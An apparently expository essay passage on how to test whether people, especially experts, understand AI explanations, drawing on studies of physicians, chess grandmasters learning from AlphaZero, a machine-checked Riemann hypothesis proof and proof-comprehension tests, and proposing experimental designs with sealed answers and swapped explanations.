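| Can the doctor state the machine's reason? | Does the doctor think it is a good one? | Final decision | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Pneumonia | The doctor did not take in the explanation |
| Yes | Yes | Pneumonia | The doctor took it in but missed the fault |
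| Yes | No | Pneumonia | Deference, haste or fear of blame |
| No | – | Heart failure | The doctor relied on their own knowledge |
| Yes | No | Heart failure | The doctor understood the explanation and acted on it |

Without the added questions, the first three doctors would count as not understanding the explanation, and the last two as understanding it. The sealed answer matters because a doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia might keep that diagnosis for good reasons of their own while seeing that the machine's reason was bad.

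The questions may also change what they measure, because a doctor who has to state the reason will read the explanation more carefully than usual. A comparison group that decides without answering them would show how large this effect is. If doctors who answer the questions reject far more of the faulty advice, the others could probably have understood the explanation but didn't read it closely. Eye tracking interferes less with how doctors read, and *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that it can show whether they return to the original evidence, which their final answer can't. However, eye tracking can't show how they interpreted that evidence.

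Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came close to this design. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. Before making a final decision, they judged whether each source supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but their response to the model depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

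| Physician's judgment of the sources | Wrong at first, adopted the model's right answer | Right at first, resisted the model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a right answer after seeing the model's wrong one 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they had judged that a source supported the model. They seldom did so when they judged its evidence to be inadequate. This is evidence against simple deference as the main cause of their mistakes, although physicians already inclined to trust the answer may have judged its sources more generously.

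The 15 cases may not all be failures of understanding, because even a careful reader can think a source supports a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate the sources but not to put the model's reason into their own words. A physician who had to write "the model recommends this drug because the guideline advises it for adults" might have noticed that the patient was a child.

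## Can a leading expert learn from a machine something no human knew?

A performance test needs people who still have something to learn, which is why the experiments on the explanatory effect used an invented chemistry and disguised games. Experts also meet this condition if the machine is better than they are at their own subject. In chess, programs have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became one of the strongest by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title.

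### Finding an idea inside a chess program

AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The program then searches through many lines of play before choosing a move. The network represents each position as long lists of numbers. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many familiar human concepts in these numbers. Schut and colleagues wanted to find unfamiliar concepts, for which nobody had a name or a set of labelled examples.

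They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a set of weights on the network's numbers.

1. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions is probably something AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they recorded the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it judged to be worse.
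3. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at every step.
4. They searched for other positions where the same weights separated good lines from bad ones. These positions became puzzles for teaching the concept.

In symbols, if z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a worse line, the weights v must satisfy

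v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Many sets of weights can do this, so Schut and colleagues chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. The network's real lists had up to 16,384 numbers, but suppose they had only three, (4, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (4, 5, 3) in the worse one. Putting all the weight on the third number separates the two lines, so that number is the candidate concept.

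Most candidates found this way are useless, perhaps because they fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore first tested whether each candidate could be taught to another machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. A student trained on the concept's puzzles improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

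The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the basic patterns that make up the lists of numbers from each set. At one of the layers they used, AlphaZero's games contained 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the same number of human patterns, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

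The two filters don't quite establish that humans can learn a concept or that it is new to them. The student network had the same design as its teacher, so a concept that passed from one to the other might still lie outside the human window. The novelty filter compares only games, so it may miss ideas that grandmasters know but seldom play because they think them too risky. Schut and colleagues describe the ideas as new combinations of elements that players already know, used in situations where they go against human principles.

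### Four grandmasters

The human test had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no explanation in words, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set.

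| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +1 |

(The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which is seven out of 16. The journal version has 15 puzzles in the last phase but still prints a gain of 6 percentage points, where its own counts give 9.)

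All four players improved, but the percentages make the gains look larger than they are. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. If the teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

The total number of puzzles solved is somewhat stronger evidence. Together the players solved 13 of 52 before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Schut and colleagues had divided the puzzles between the two phases at random, so the final set could have been easier only by luck. Dividing the same results at random would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about three times in 100, so the improvement was probably real.

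Schut and colleagues' own analysis is by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant, at seven times its standard error, but that figure does not fit their counts. Changes come in whole puzzles, and no combination of eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average has a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error. Ignoring the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by luck about one time in nine.

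Even if the players' improvement was real, it may not have come from learning the concepts. They had just seen AlphaZero make a dozen or more strange, quiet moves, and may simply have started to look for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that players at this level already look for ideas that aren't obvious. A control group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The study included this control for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

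Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right. It is decent evidence that studying a stronger machine's play can help some of the world's best players choose more of its moves, but much weaker evidence that the players learned the 13 concepts.

### Playing the machine's move

The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how often players agreed with AlphaZero. According to the preprint, players sometimes named AlphaZero's move while thinking aloud and then chose another, which Schut and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Such a player may have understood the machine's idea and judged it inferior, but would get the same score as a player who never saw the move. A player can also choose AlphaZero's move for an ordinary reason without noticing the plan behind it.

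One of the puzzles shows that a move alone may not reveal its purpose. The grandmaster played White's natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black chases it away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual values (nine points for six), and has the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

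A player who understood this could explain the purpose of the detour and would not play it if Black's pawn had already moved. But a player could also find the same first move just by noticing that AlphaZero often provokes pawn moves. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four, which could reflect either understanding the idea or noticing the pattern.

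The players also summarized their thinking in their own words at each stage, and these summaries could be better evidence than the moves. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". This account is specific, but the player gave it while able to see AlphaZero's solution. Schut and colleagues have not released the individual answers, for privacy reasons, so nobody else can score them.

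Scoring them would be difficult anyway, because no concept has an agreed statement to compare them with. Schut and colleagues suggest that this one involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but that would describe much of good chess, and they admit that it isn't obvious exactly what its puzzles have in common. The only exact definition of the concept is a list of weights. A grandmaster might have learned half of the concept, or a similar idea that often leads to the same move.

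The teaching method may also have made learning harder than necessary. The players could study AlphaZero's continuations but could not try their own move and see the refutation. Schut and colleagues propose allowing this in future. It would help players understand why the natural move is wrong, which is usually the question that matters most to a strong player.

The International Masters who failed to beat Thompson's table in 1977 wanted the key ideas behind its defence but got only moves. The grandmasters saw whole plans, selected because they had something in common, but still had to work out the idea for themselves.

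### A proof too long to read

Chess players can at least follow a machine's plan from beginning to end, but Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long to follow in full.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics) give four grounds for certifying the proof: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Torres notes that Kevin Buzzard had published these four criteria eight days before the proof appeared. All four concern correctness, and a person could confirm them without learning any number theory beyond the statement itself.

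Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the proof himself. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written program accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. The proof is correct. But Alpöge had published no paper with it, only the code and what Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes as a four-page note. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even at one page a minute for eight hours a day, a mathematician would need about 520 days to go through them.

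Much of that length was unnecessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17 million. They also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one. A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to follow, because it may leave out things a reader needs.

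Torres collected reactions from the first days after the release, in which mathematicians spoke more about the work ahead than about what they had understood. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so few people would know all the ingredients. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano were already discussing what the new ideas could make possible. Alpöge had guided Claude for months and presumably understands the strategy better than most, but nobody has tested how much of the finished proof he could explain.

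Rubinstein's guide to the proof gives the most detailed picture of what exists in human-readable form. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements in classical language but doesn't completely prove any of them.

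Lean has checked the whole proof, including these thirteen statements, but readers of the guide still have to trust the machine on them. Mathematicians can replace them one by one with arguments that people can follow, so the number left is a useful measure of progress. However, a complete guide would show only that a readable account exists. An AI system can help to write 265 pages that its human co-author only partly understands, so the guide itself is not evidence that anyone understands the proof.

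### Questions for the reader of a proof

Mathematics teachers have long faced a version of this problem, because a student can copy out a correct proof without understanding it. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) divides understanding of a proof into seven parts that a teacher can test separately. It extends an earlier model for school geometry by adding questions about the proof as a whole to questions about its individual lines.

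Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to illustrate all seven. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The new number has a prime factor, which can't be on the list because dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains every prime.

| What the question tests | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
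| Meaning of terms and statements | What is a prime factor of 12? | 2 or 3, a prime that divides it exactly |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof assume that the new number is prime? | No, only that it has a prime factor |
| Links between statements | Why can't 3 divide the new number if 3 is on the list? | It leaves a remainder of 1 |
| High-level idea | Sum up the proof in one sentence | Any finite list of primes can be used to find one that is missing |
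| Main components | What does the step about remainders contribute? | It shows that the prime factor is new |
| Method | How could you find a new prime that is 3 more than a multiple of 4? | Multiply the listed primes of that kind by 4 and subtract 1, then look among the factors |
| Relation to examples | What happens with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13? | The new number is 30,031 = 59 × 509, and both factors are missing from the list |

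A student can answer the first three kinds of question by reading line by line, without knowing why anyone would add 1. The last four are harder to answer that way. Mathematicians whom Mejia-Ramos and colleagues consulted mentioned two other signs of understanding: recognizing where a proof stops being routine and why the obvious approach fails.

Students may try to answer even a good question by matching symbols. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest asking why a particular choice in the proof was appropriate, or offering a bad choice and asking what goes wrong. For Euclid's proof, one could ask what would happen if we added 2 instead of 1. With the list 2, 3 and 5, the new number would be 32, whose only prime factor is already on the list. Like the questions about changing a single finding in an X-ray, this counterfactual question is hard to answer from memory.

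Such tests are practical in a classroom. A lecturer at the University of Edinburgh used the seven parts to write multiple-choice questions for a third-year course, and *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) reports a mean score of about 75 per cent. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis's *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* reports three experiments in which students understood proofs better after working through a short booklet that trained them to explain the logical links to themselves. The training did not change the proofs, so a poor score can reflect how someone reads as well as how clearly the proof is written.

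The checks that Rubinstein lists for the Riemann proof, his own and other people's, examine the code rather than a reader, so they are not tests of this kind. But the seven parts help to describe what a reader has to work with. Lean makes the logical status of every statement and the links between statements completely explicit. Anyone can look up what a given line depends on, much as anyone could look up a move in Thompson's table. The code helps far less with the high-level idea or the purpose of each component.

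Rubinstein's guide begins to fill that gap. The main inequality is a candidate for the central idea, the thirteen statements divide the rest into components, and the guide works through the simplest case in full as an example. An examiner could already ask a number theorist how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality, or which of the thirteen statements would fail if a particular assumption were weaker. The question about method would be the most demanding, since the reader would have to adapt the argument to a new theorem, but also the easiest to mark, because a computer could check the new proof. The reader would have to work without an AI system, though, or the examiner would mainly be testing the AI system.

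Perhaps no single person will ever pass such an examination on the whole proof. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adopts the view that a group can understand something none of its members fully grasps, if they can rely on one another's knowledge. Thirteen specialists might each master one of the thirteen statements. An examiner would then also have to test whether they can combine their parts, for example by asking how changing one specialist's statement would affect another's.

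### Judging AI scientists by their teaching

Not everyone thinks scientific success should require human understanding. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some AI discoveries will rely on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to each other but not to us, so that trying to understand them would only slow progress. But it mainly argues for systems that explain, partly because it is harder to supervise a system or find its limits when it predicts without explaining. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues more firmly that an archive of correct findings nobody can explain does not achieve the aim of science.

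In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who led the development of the Robot Scientist, proposes that an AI system that makes discoveries should also be able to teach them. This makes understanding something that can be tested. The strongest evidence would be that scientists taught by the system can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments they couldn't before. The test extends Michie's ultra-strong criterion from learners in an experiment to scientists at the forefront of their field.

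The proposal is part of King's nine criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. King wants separate evidence for each criterion. Independent experiment, observation or proof can establish that a claim is correct, but evidence that an explanation is good has to come from a controlled study of human performance. By this standard, there is excellent evidence that the Riemann proof is correct, but no controlled study has yet shown that anyone learned from it.

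King adds that the explanation must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery. An examiner would have to assess faithfulness separately from performance, because a simplified story can make scientists better at predicting observations while misrepresenting the machine's reasons. King also expects different scientists to need different explanations, and wants each kind tested on the people it is meant for. A mathematician's success with a set of equations would not show that a biologist could use them.

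The grandmaster study is close to what King has in mind. Its participants were at the top of their field, the machine was better than they were, and the final puzzles were new to them. But it lacked the comparison group that Michie's criterion requires. In chess, that group could spend the same time going through AlphaZero's games without the selected puzzles. If the group improved just as much, the grandmasters would still have learned from the machine, but the search for concepts would not explain their improvement.

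The proposal is harder to apply in mathematics, because researchers can do new things with a discovery they don't understand at all. For decades, number theorists have proved results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. They can now drop that condition, and anyone can build on those results without reading the proof. In King's terms, they can solve problems they couldn't solve before, yet all they have learned from the machine is that the hypothesis is true. To test whether they have learned the proof, they would need to be given problems that its method helps solve but the theorem doesn't, such as proving a similar result for functions the theorem doesn't cover.

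## How can understanding be tested in people who already know the subject?

The grandmasters could improve because AlphaZero plays chess better than they do. Many experts work with machines that are only slightly better than they are, or no better, and their prior knowledge then makes every test harder to interpret. It raises their starting scores, differs from one expert to the next, and can lead them to the right answer whatever the explanation contains. Mestha and colleagues say in a footnote that it is difficult to establish baselines for specialists with differing expertise in complex subjects.

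Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, recorded such baselines for eight practising radiologists. Each radiologist looked at prostate scans of 75 patients and judged whether each had significant cancer. They then saw the machine's prediction, with an outline of any tumour it had found, and could change their answers. Biopsies had established the right answers, and the machine was correct for 52 of the 75 patients. The following scores are calculated from the counts published for each radiologist.

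| Radiologist | Disagreed with the machine at first | Right alone | Right after seeing its answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 29 | 43 | 49 | +6 |
| P7 | 25 | 43 | 46 | +3 |
| P4 | 24 | 46 | 50 | +4 |
| P5 | 24 | 46 | 50 | +4 |
| P8 | 23 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| P1 | 22 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| P3 | 8 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| P6 | 26 | 52 | 51 | −1 |

The four radiologists with the lowest initial scores gained 17 correct diagnoses between them, and the four with the highest gained one. The lower-scoring four had made more mistakes that the machine could correct, so their larger gain doesn't mean that they understood it better. P6 gained two correct diagnoses by following the machine and lost three by abandoning correct answers that the machine had also given, so the machine didn't mislead P6.

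### Why prior knowledge can't simply be removed

An experimenter might hope to avoid the problem by testing people who know nothing about the subject. But Chen and colleagues prove that this also removes much of what an explanation could do. Their argument depends on where an explanation comes from:

```
patient ──> ill or healthy
patient ──> machine ──> prediction and explanation ──> person
```

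Suppose the machine diagnoses pneumonia and gives the patient's age, 84, as its reason. A person who knows no medicine can learn from this that the machine relies on age, and may predict its next answer better. But the machine produced the prediction and the explanation from the same information about the patient, so once the person has seen the prediction, the explanation gives no further evidence about whether the patient is ill. The person can do no better than follow the machine. But a doctor who knows that most 84-year-olds don't have pneumonia can see that the reason is weak and that the machine may be wrong.

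The theorem has two parts. When the machine's prediction is hidden, an explanation can improve anyone's understanding of the machine. When the prediction is visible, an explanation can improve a person's understanding of the subject or of the machine's errors, beyond what the prediction alone does, only if the person has some relevant intuitions about the subject. So a person without such intuitions can never use explanations to do better than the machine.

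This is consistent with the invented chemistry experiment, in which students knew nothing of the subject and still improved. Those students had to answer without seeing the machine's predictions, and because the machine's rules were correct, learning to reproduce its answers was as good as learning the subject.

The proof assumes that the prediction is the best one the machine can make, and that the explanation is derived from the machine alone. The second assumption is easy to break on purpose. If the explanation includes the fact that the machine is right only 60 per cent of the time when it relies on age, even a person who knows no medicine learns something about the machine's errors. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information.

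At the other extreme, a person who already knows every right answer, like the physician with the blood readings, doesn't need an explanation to decide. So explanations can improve decisions only for people who know something about the subject but not everything. Most working experts are in this position, so experimenters have to measure prior knowledge rather than get rid of it.

Experts in this position can also learn something new about the subject. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that detects fake hotel reviews and highlights the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This looks absurd at first. But people who invent a review tend to give few specific details, such as the street, so they may name only the city. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews. (The word was also a clue for a duller reason, because the fake reviews in that collection were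 all about hotels in Chicago.)

### Agreement with intuitions removed or contradicted

Chen and colleagues then tested how intuitions affect agreement. They asked 242 Americans to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given only the person's age and education. Each profile described either a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties whose education ended after middle school. The experimenters showed participants a simulated machine's prediction and which of the two features had influenced it more. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which removed most of their intuitions about income.

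People who saw only letters agreed with the machine 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a machine when they lack intuitions. That is plausible, but the gap depends on which predictions were chosen, and half of them contradicted the common belief that education matters more than age. With fewer such predictions, the people who saw the real names would have agreed more often, and the gap might have disappeared or reversed.

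The more informative result comes from the 70 people in the second group who said that education mattered more and that income rises with both features.

| Machine's prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What education suggests | Education | 90.7% |
| What education suggests | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. Highlighting the "wrong" feature reduced agreement by seven percentage points (p = .017), or 10 judgments out of 140. Changing the prediction reduced it by about 60 points or more, but people who ignored the explanations would have shown that drop too. People did respond to the explanations, but their existing beliefs about income affected their agreement far more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments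 do not directly validate the theorem, since they measured agreement and not whether anyone understood more.

### Little room to improve

A ceiling effect occurs when people score so close to the maximum that a test can't show an improvement. Suppose an explanation halves everyone's mistakes. A novice's score rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and an expert's rises from 94 to 97. The novice's gain looks about eight times as large, even though the explanation helped both equally. On a test of 20 cases, the expert's gain is less than one case.

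Consultant360's *Multinational Study* summarizes an experiment in which 61 radiologists from 17 countries read prostate scans with and without a machine's help. With it, they detected 96.8 per cent of significant cancers, up from 94.3, and correctly cleared 50.1 per cent of other patients, up from 46.7. The second gain is larger in percentage points, but missed cancers fell by 44 per cent and false alarms by only 6 per cent. Reporting both the points gained and the share of mistakes removed helps distinguish a small effect from little room for improvement.

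### Explanations that hinder experts

Explanations can also make experts do worse. Educational psychologists use the term "expertise reversal effect" for support that helps novices but stops helping, or does harm, as people learn more. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* cites an experiment in which explanatory text beside an animation helped novices, but experts did better without it. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, relates the effect to working memory. Guidance saves novices effort, but experts have to read it and fit it to what they already know.

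If a radiologist does worse with a machine's explanation, it may be because the explanation was redundant rather than unclear. It is uncertain how often this happens to senior professionals. Kalyuga cautions that "expertise" in this research means knowledge of a particular kind of task, which a student can acquire in a few lessons, rather than high-level professional expertise.

A ceiling on scores can also look like a reversal. In *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds*, adding pictures to easy problems seemed to affect the best and weakest pupils differently. But the best pupils averaged 9.0 out of 10 with pictures and 9.5 without, which left almost no room for a difference to show. Their scores on harder problems, and their times on both kinds, showed no sign of a reversal. To demonstrate one, an experimenter needs a test on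 which the experts could have scored clearly higher than they did.

### Improvement through practice

People also get better at a test by taking it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people predict how an image classifier would label pictures. In each of three rounds, participants studied examples and then made predictions with the explanations hidden. Some studied the examples without explanations. Others also saw heat maps of what the classifier had used, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, which contain no information about the classifier. The table gives each group's accuracy in the first and third rounds. For the group with real heat maps, it shows results for the type that proved most useful overall.

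| Pictures | No maps | Uninformative maps | Real maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 70.1 → 78.6% | 72.0 → 80.2% | 83.0 → 86.3% |
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7 → 62.9% | 53.3 → 61.4% | 68.7 → 78.0% |
| Photographs, half of them misclassified | 58.8 → 58.8% | 60.7 → 48.5% | 50.3 → 61.4% |

On leaves, people who never saw a map improved by 8.5 points. If an experimenter had tested one group first without maps and then with them, and had found the same scores of 70.1 and 86.3 per cent, the maps would have seemed to add 16.2 points, though practice alone could account for about half of that. Colin and colleagues criticize an earlier study for using this order, since its participants always saw the images without explanations first.

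Experts don't need practice at their own subject, but they may still need to get used to the machine and the questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 of the scans again at least 30 days later, this time with the machine's answer visible from the start. Accuracy with the machine's help was 65.7 per cent the first time and 64.7 per cent the second, so there was no sign that practice or remembering the scans had helped. Between the two sessions, the radiologists learned only their overall scores, not the answers to particular scans.

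### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed answers | What the expert already thought | Time, and perhaps a reluctance to change a recorded answer |
| Cases chosen for disagreement | Right answers that come from prior knowledge | Scores that no longer describe ordinary work |
| Explanations swapped between cases | The effect of seeing any explanation at all | Misleading material, which rules out real patients |
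| Crossover designs | Differences between experts and between sets of cases | Lessons from the first half carry over into the second |
| Delayed retests | Memory of particular cases | Weeks of waiting, dropouts, and other learning in the meantime |
| Invented tasks | All knowledge of the subject | The expertise itself |

Chen, Liu and colleagues' radiologists took about 145 seconds per scan when they committed to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, compared with 116 later, when they saw the machine's answer first but also already knew the procedure. After answering first, they changed their diagnosis in only 37 of the 181 cases where they had disagreed with the machine. When they kept their own diagnosis, they were right just 44 per cent of the time. They ended up agreeing with the machine in 75.5 per cent of cases when they had answered first and 78.4 per cent when they hadn't, so committing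 to an answer may have made them only slightly more stubborn.

Researchers can also record what experts think the reasons for a prediction are before showing them the machine's explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants first judged whether certain feature values made a positive result more or less likely, and the experimenters compared these judgments with SHAP's results. People learn little from an explanation that matches what they already believe, and a low score on it means something different from a low score on an explanation that contradicts their beliefs.

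Researchers can test understanding even in people who know the subject by choosing cases where the machine's answer differs from the one those people would give. Colin and colleagues' third task used everyday photographs, but knowing the right label did not help, because the classifier had mislabelled half of them. None of the six kinds of map tested gave a consistent benefit in this task. The maps did help with huskies and wolves, where the classifier was relying on the snow or grass in the background. People who know a subject can therefore learn a machine's faults from an explanation, at least when the fault is simple.

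Crossover designs suit experts because experts are scarce. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) criticizes a study that divided 20 specialists among ten conditions. Each condition's result depended on only ten answers, five from each of two people, so one unusually good specialist could have made a condition look successful. In the crossover used in the SHAP experiment, one group saw the first set of cases with explanations and the second set without, and the other group did the reverse. This design compares each person's performance with and without explanations, and an easier set of cases favours neither condition.

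The crudest remedies are to wait between tests or to invent a task. After a month, an experimenter can reuse the same cases, but a radiologist may have read hundreds of other scans by then. An invented task, like the wavy lines, gives the cleanest measurement but can't show whether a radiologist understands a machine's explanations about lungs.

### Explanations that belong to another case

Swapped explanations work like a placebo in a drug trial. The expert sees the machine's real prediction for a patient with the explanation it gave for a different patient. The text is just as long, fluent and professional, but its reasons don't apply to this patient. If experts do equally well with real and swapped explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

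In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), control groups showed that a machine's guesses helped people, but its explanations added no detectable benefit. More than a thousand people guessed the age of faces in photographs, a task everyone has some experience of. Those who worked alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Those who also saw the machine's guess and a heat map of the parts of the face it had used were wrong by 8.0 years. The average error was 8.4 years with the machine's guess and no map, 8.5 with a map from a different, faulty machine, and 8.7 with a random map that pointed away from the face. None of the differences between the four groups that saw a guess was significant.

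Besides swapping explanations between cases to test whether they fit the case, an experimenter can swap them between people to test whether they fit the reader. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), 122 participants each read four versions of explanations of recommendations, including one organized to suit their own way of interpreting such texts and one organized to suit somebody else's. The experimenters rotated the order of the versions and their pairing with topics through 16 schedules.

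### A design for eight radiologists

An experiment can combine these remedies with as few people as Chen, Liu and colleagues had. Suppose eight radiologists work with a machine that labels chest X-rays "Covid" or "not Covid".

1. Each radiologist gives sealed answers until there are 24 X-rays on which they disagree with the machine. The machine is right about 12 of them and wrong about 12.
2. The experimenter randomly assigns half of each 12 to appear with the machine's real explanation. The others appear with an explanation from another patient who got the same label for a different reason.
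3. The radiologist sees the label and the explanation, and makes a final diagnosis. Some X-rays on which the two agreed are mixed in, so that the machine doesn't always contradict the radiologist.
4. The experimenter compares each radiologist's score on the 12 real explanations with the same radiologist's score on the 12 swapped ones.

With only two possible labels, either the radiologist or the machine must be right whenever they disagree. Every radiologist therefore starts with 6 out of 12 in both halves, regardless of skill, which solves the problem of baselines. A radiologist who always defers to the machine, or never does, also ends with 6. The only way to score higher is to tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Some radiologists will manage this just by looking at the X-ray again, but they can do that equally well in both halves.

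For example, a radiologist given the real explanations might adopt five of the machine's six right answers and one of its six wrong ones, and score 10. Given swapped explanations, the same radiologist might adopt three right answers and two wrong ones, and score 7.

If the content of the explanations made no difference, each radiologist would be equally likely to do better with either kind, leaving ties aside. The chance of a result at least this good is then:

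| Radiologists who do better with real explanations | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| All 8 | 1 in 256 (0.4%) |
| At least 7 | 9 in 256 (3.5%) |
| At least 6 | 37 in 256 (14%) |

If six out of eight radiologists do better with real explanations, that is weak evidence. Among 16 radiologists, chance alone would produce the same proportion or higher, 12 or more, only 4 per cent of the time. A test with eight radiologists can also easily miss a real effect. If real explanations gave each of them an 80 per cent chance of doing better, seven or more would do better only about half the time.

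With so few people, a test is more informative if it uses the size of each change as well as its direction. In the prostate study, five radiologists improved, one got worse and two stayed the same. Counting only the direction, and ignoring the ties, a result at least this good would occur by chance 11 per cent of the time. But the improvements ranged from two to six cases, and the decline was only one case. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a total gain as large as theirs, 18 cases, would occur 3 per cent of the time. Chen, Liu and colleagues report an even smaller probability for accuracy (p = .009), because they resampled individual diagnoses instead of radiologists. Their method tests whether these eight people improved, which is easier to establish than whether other radiologists would.

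The design takes a lot of experts' time. In the prostate study, the machine was wrong and the radiologist disagreed with it in 12 per cent of cases. Finding 12 such cases would therefore take about 100 scans, or nearly three and a half hours at the radiologists' pace. P3, who disagreed with the machine only eight times, would have needed about 300 scans.

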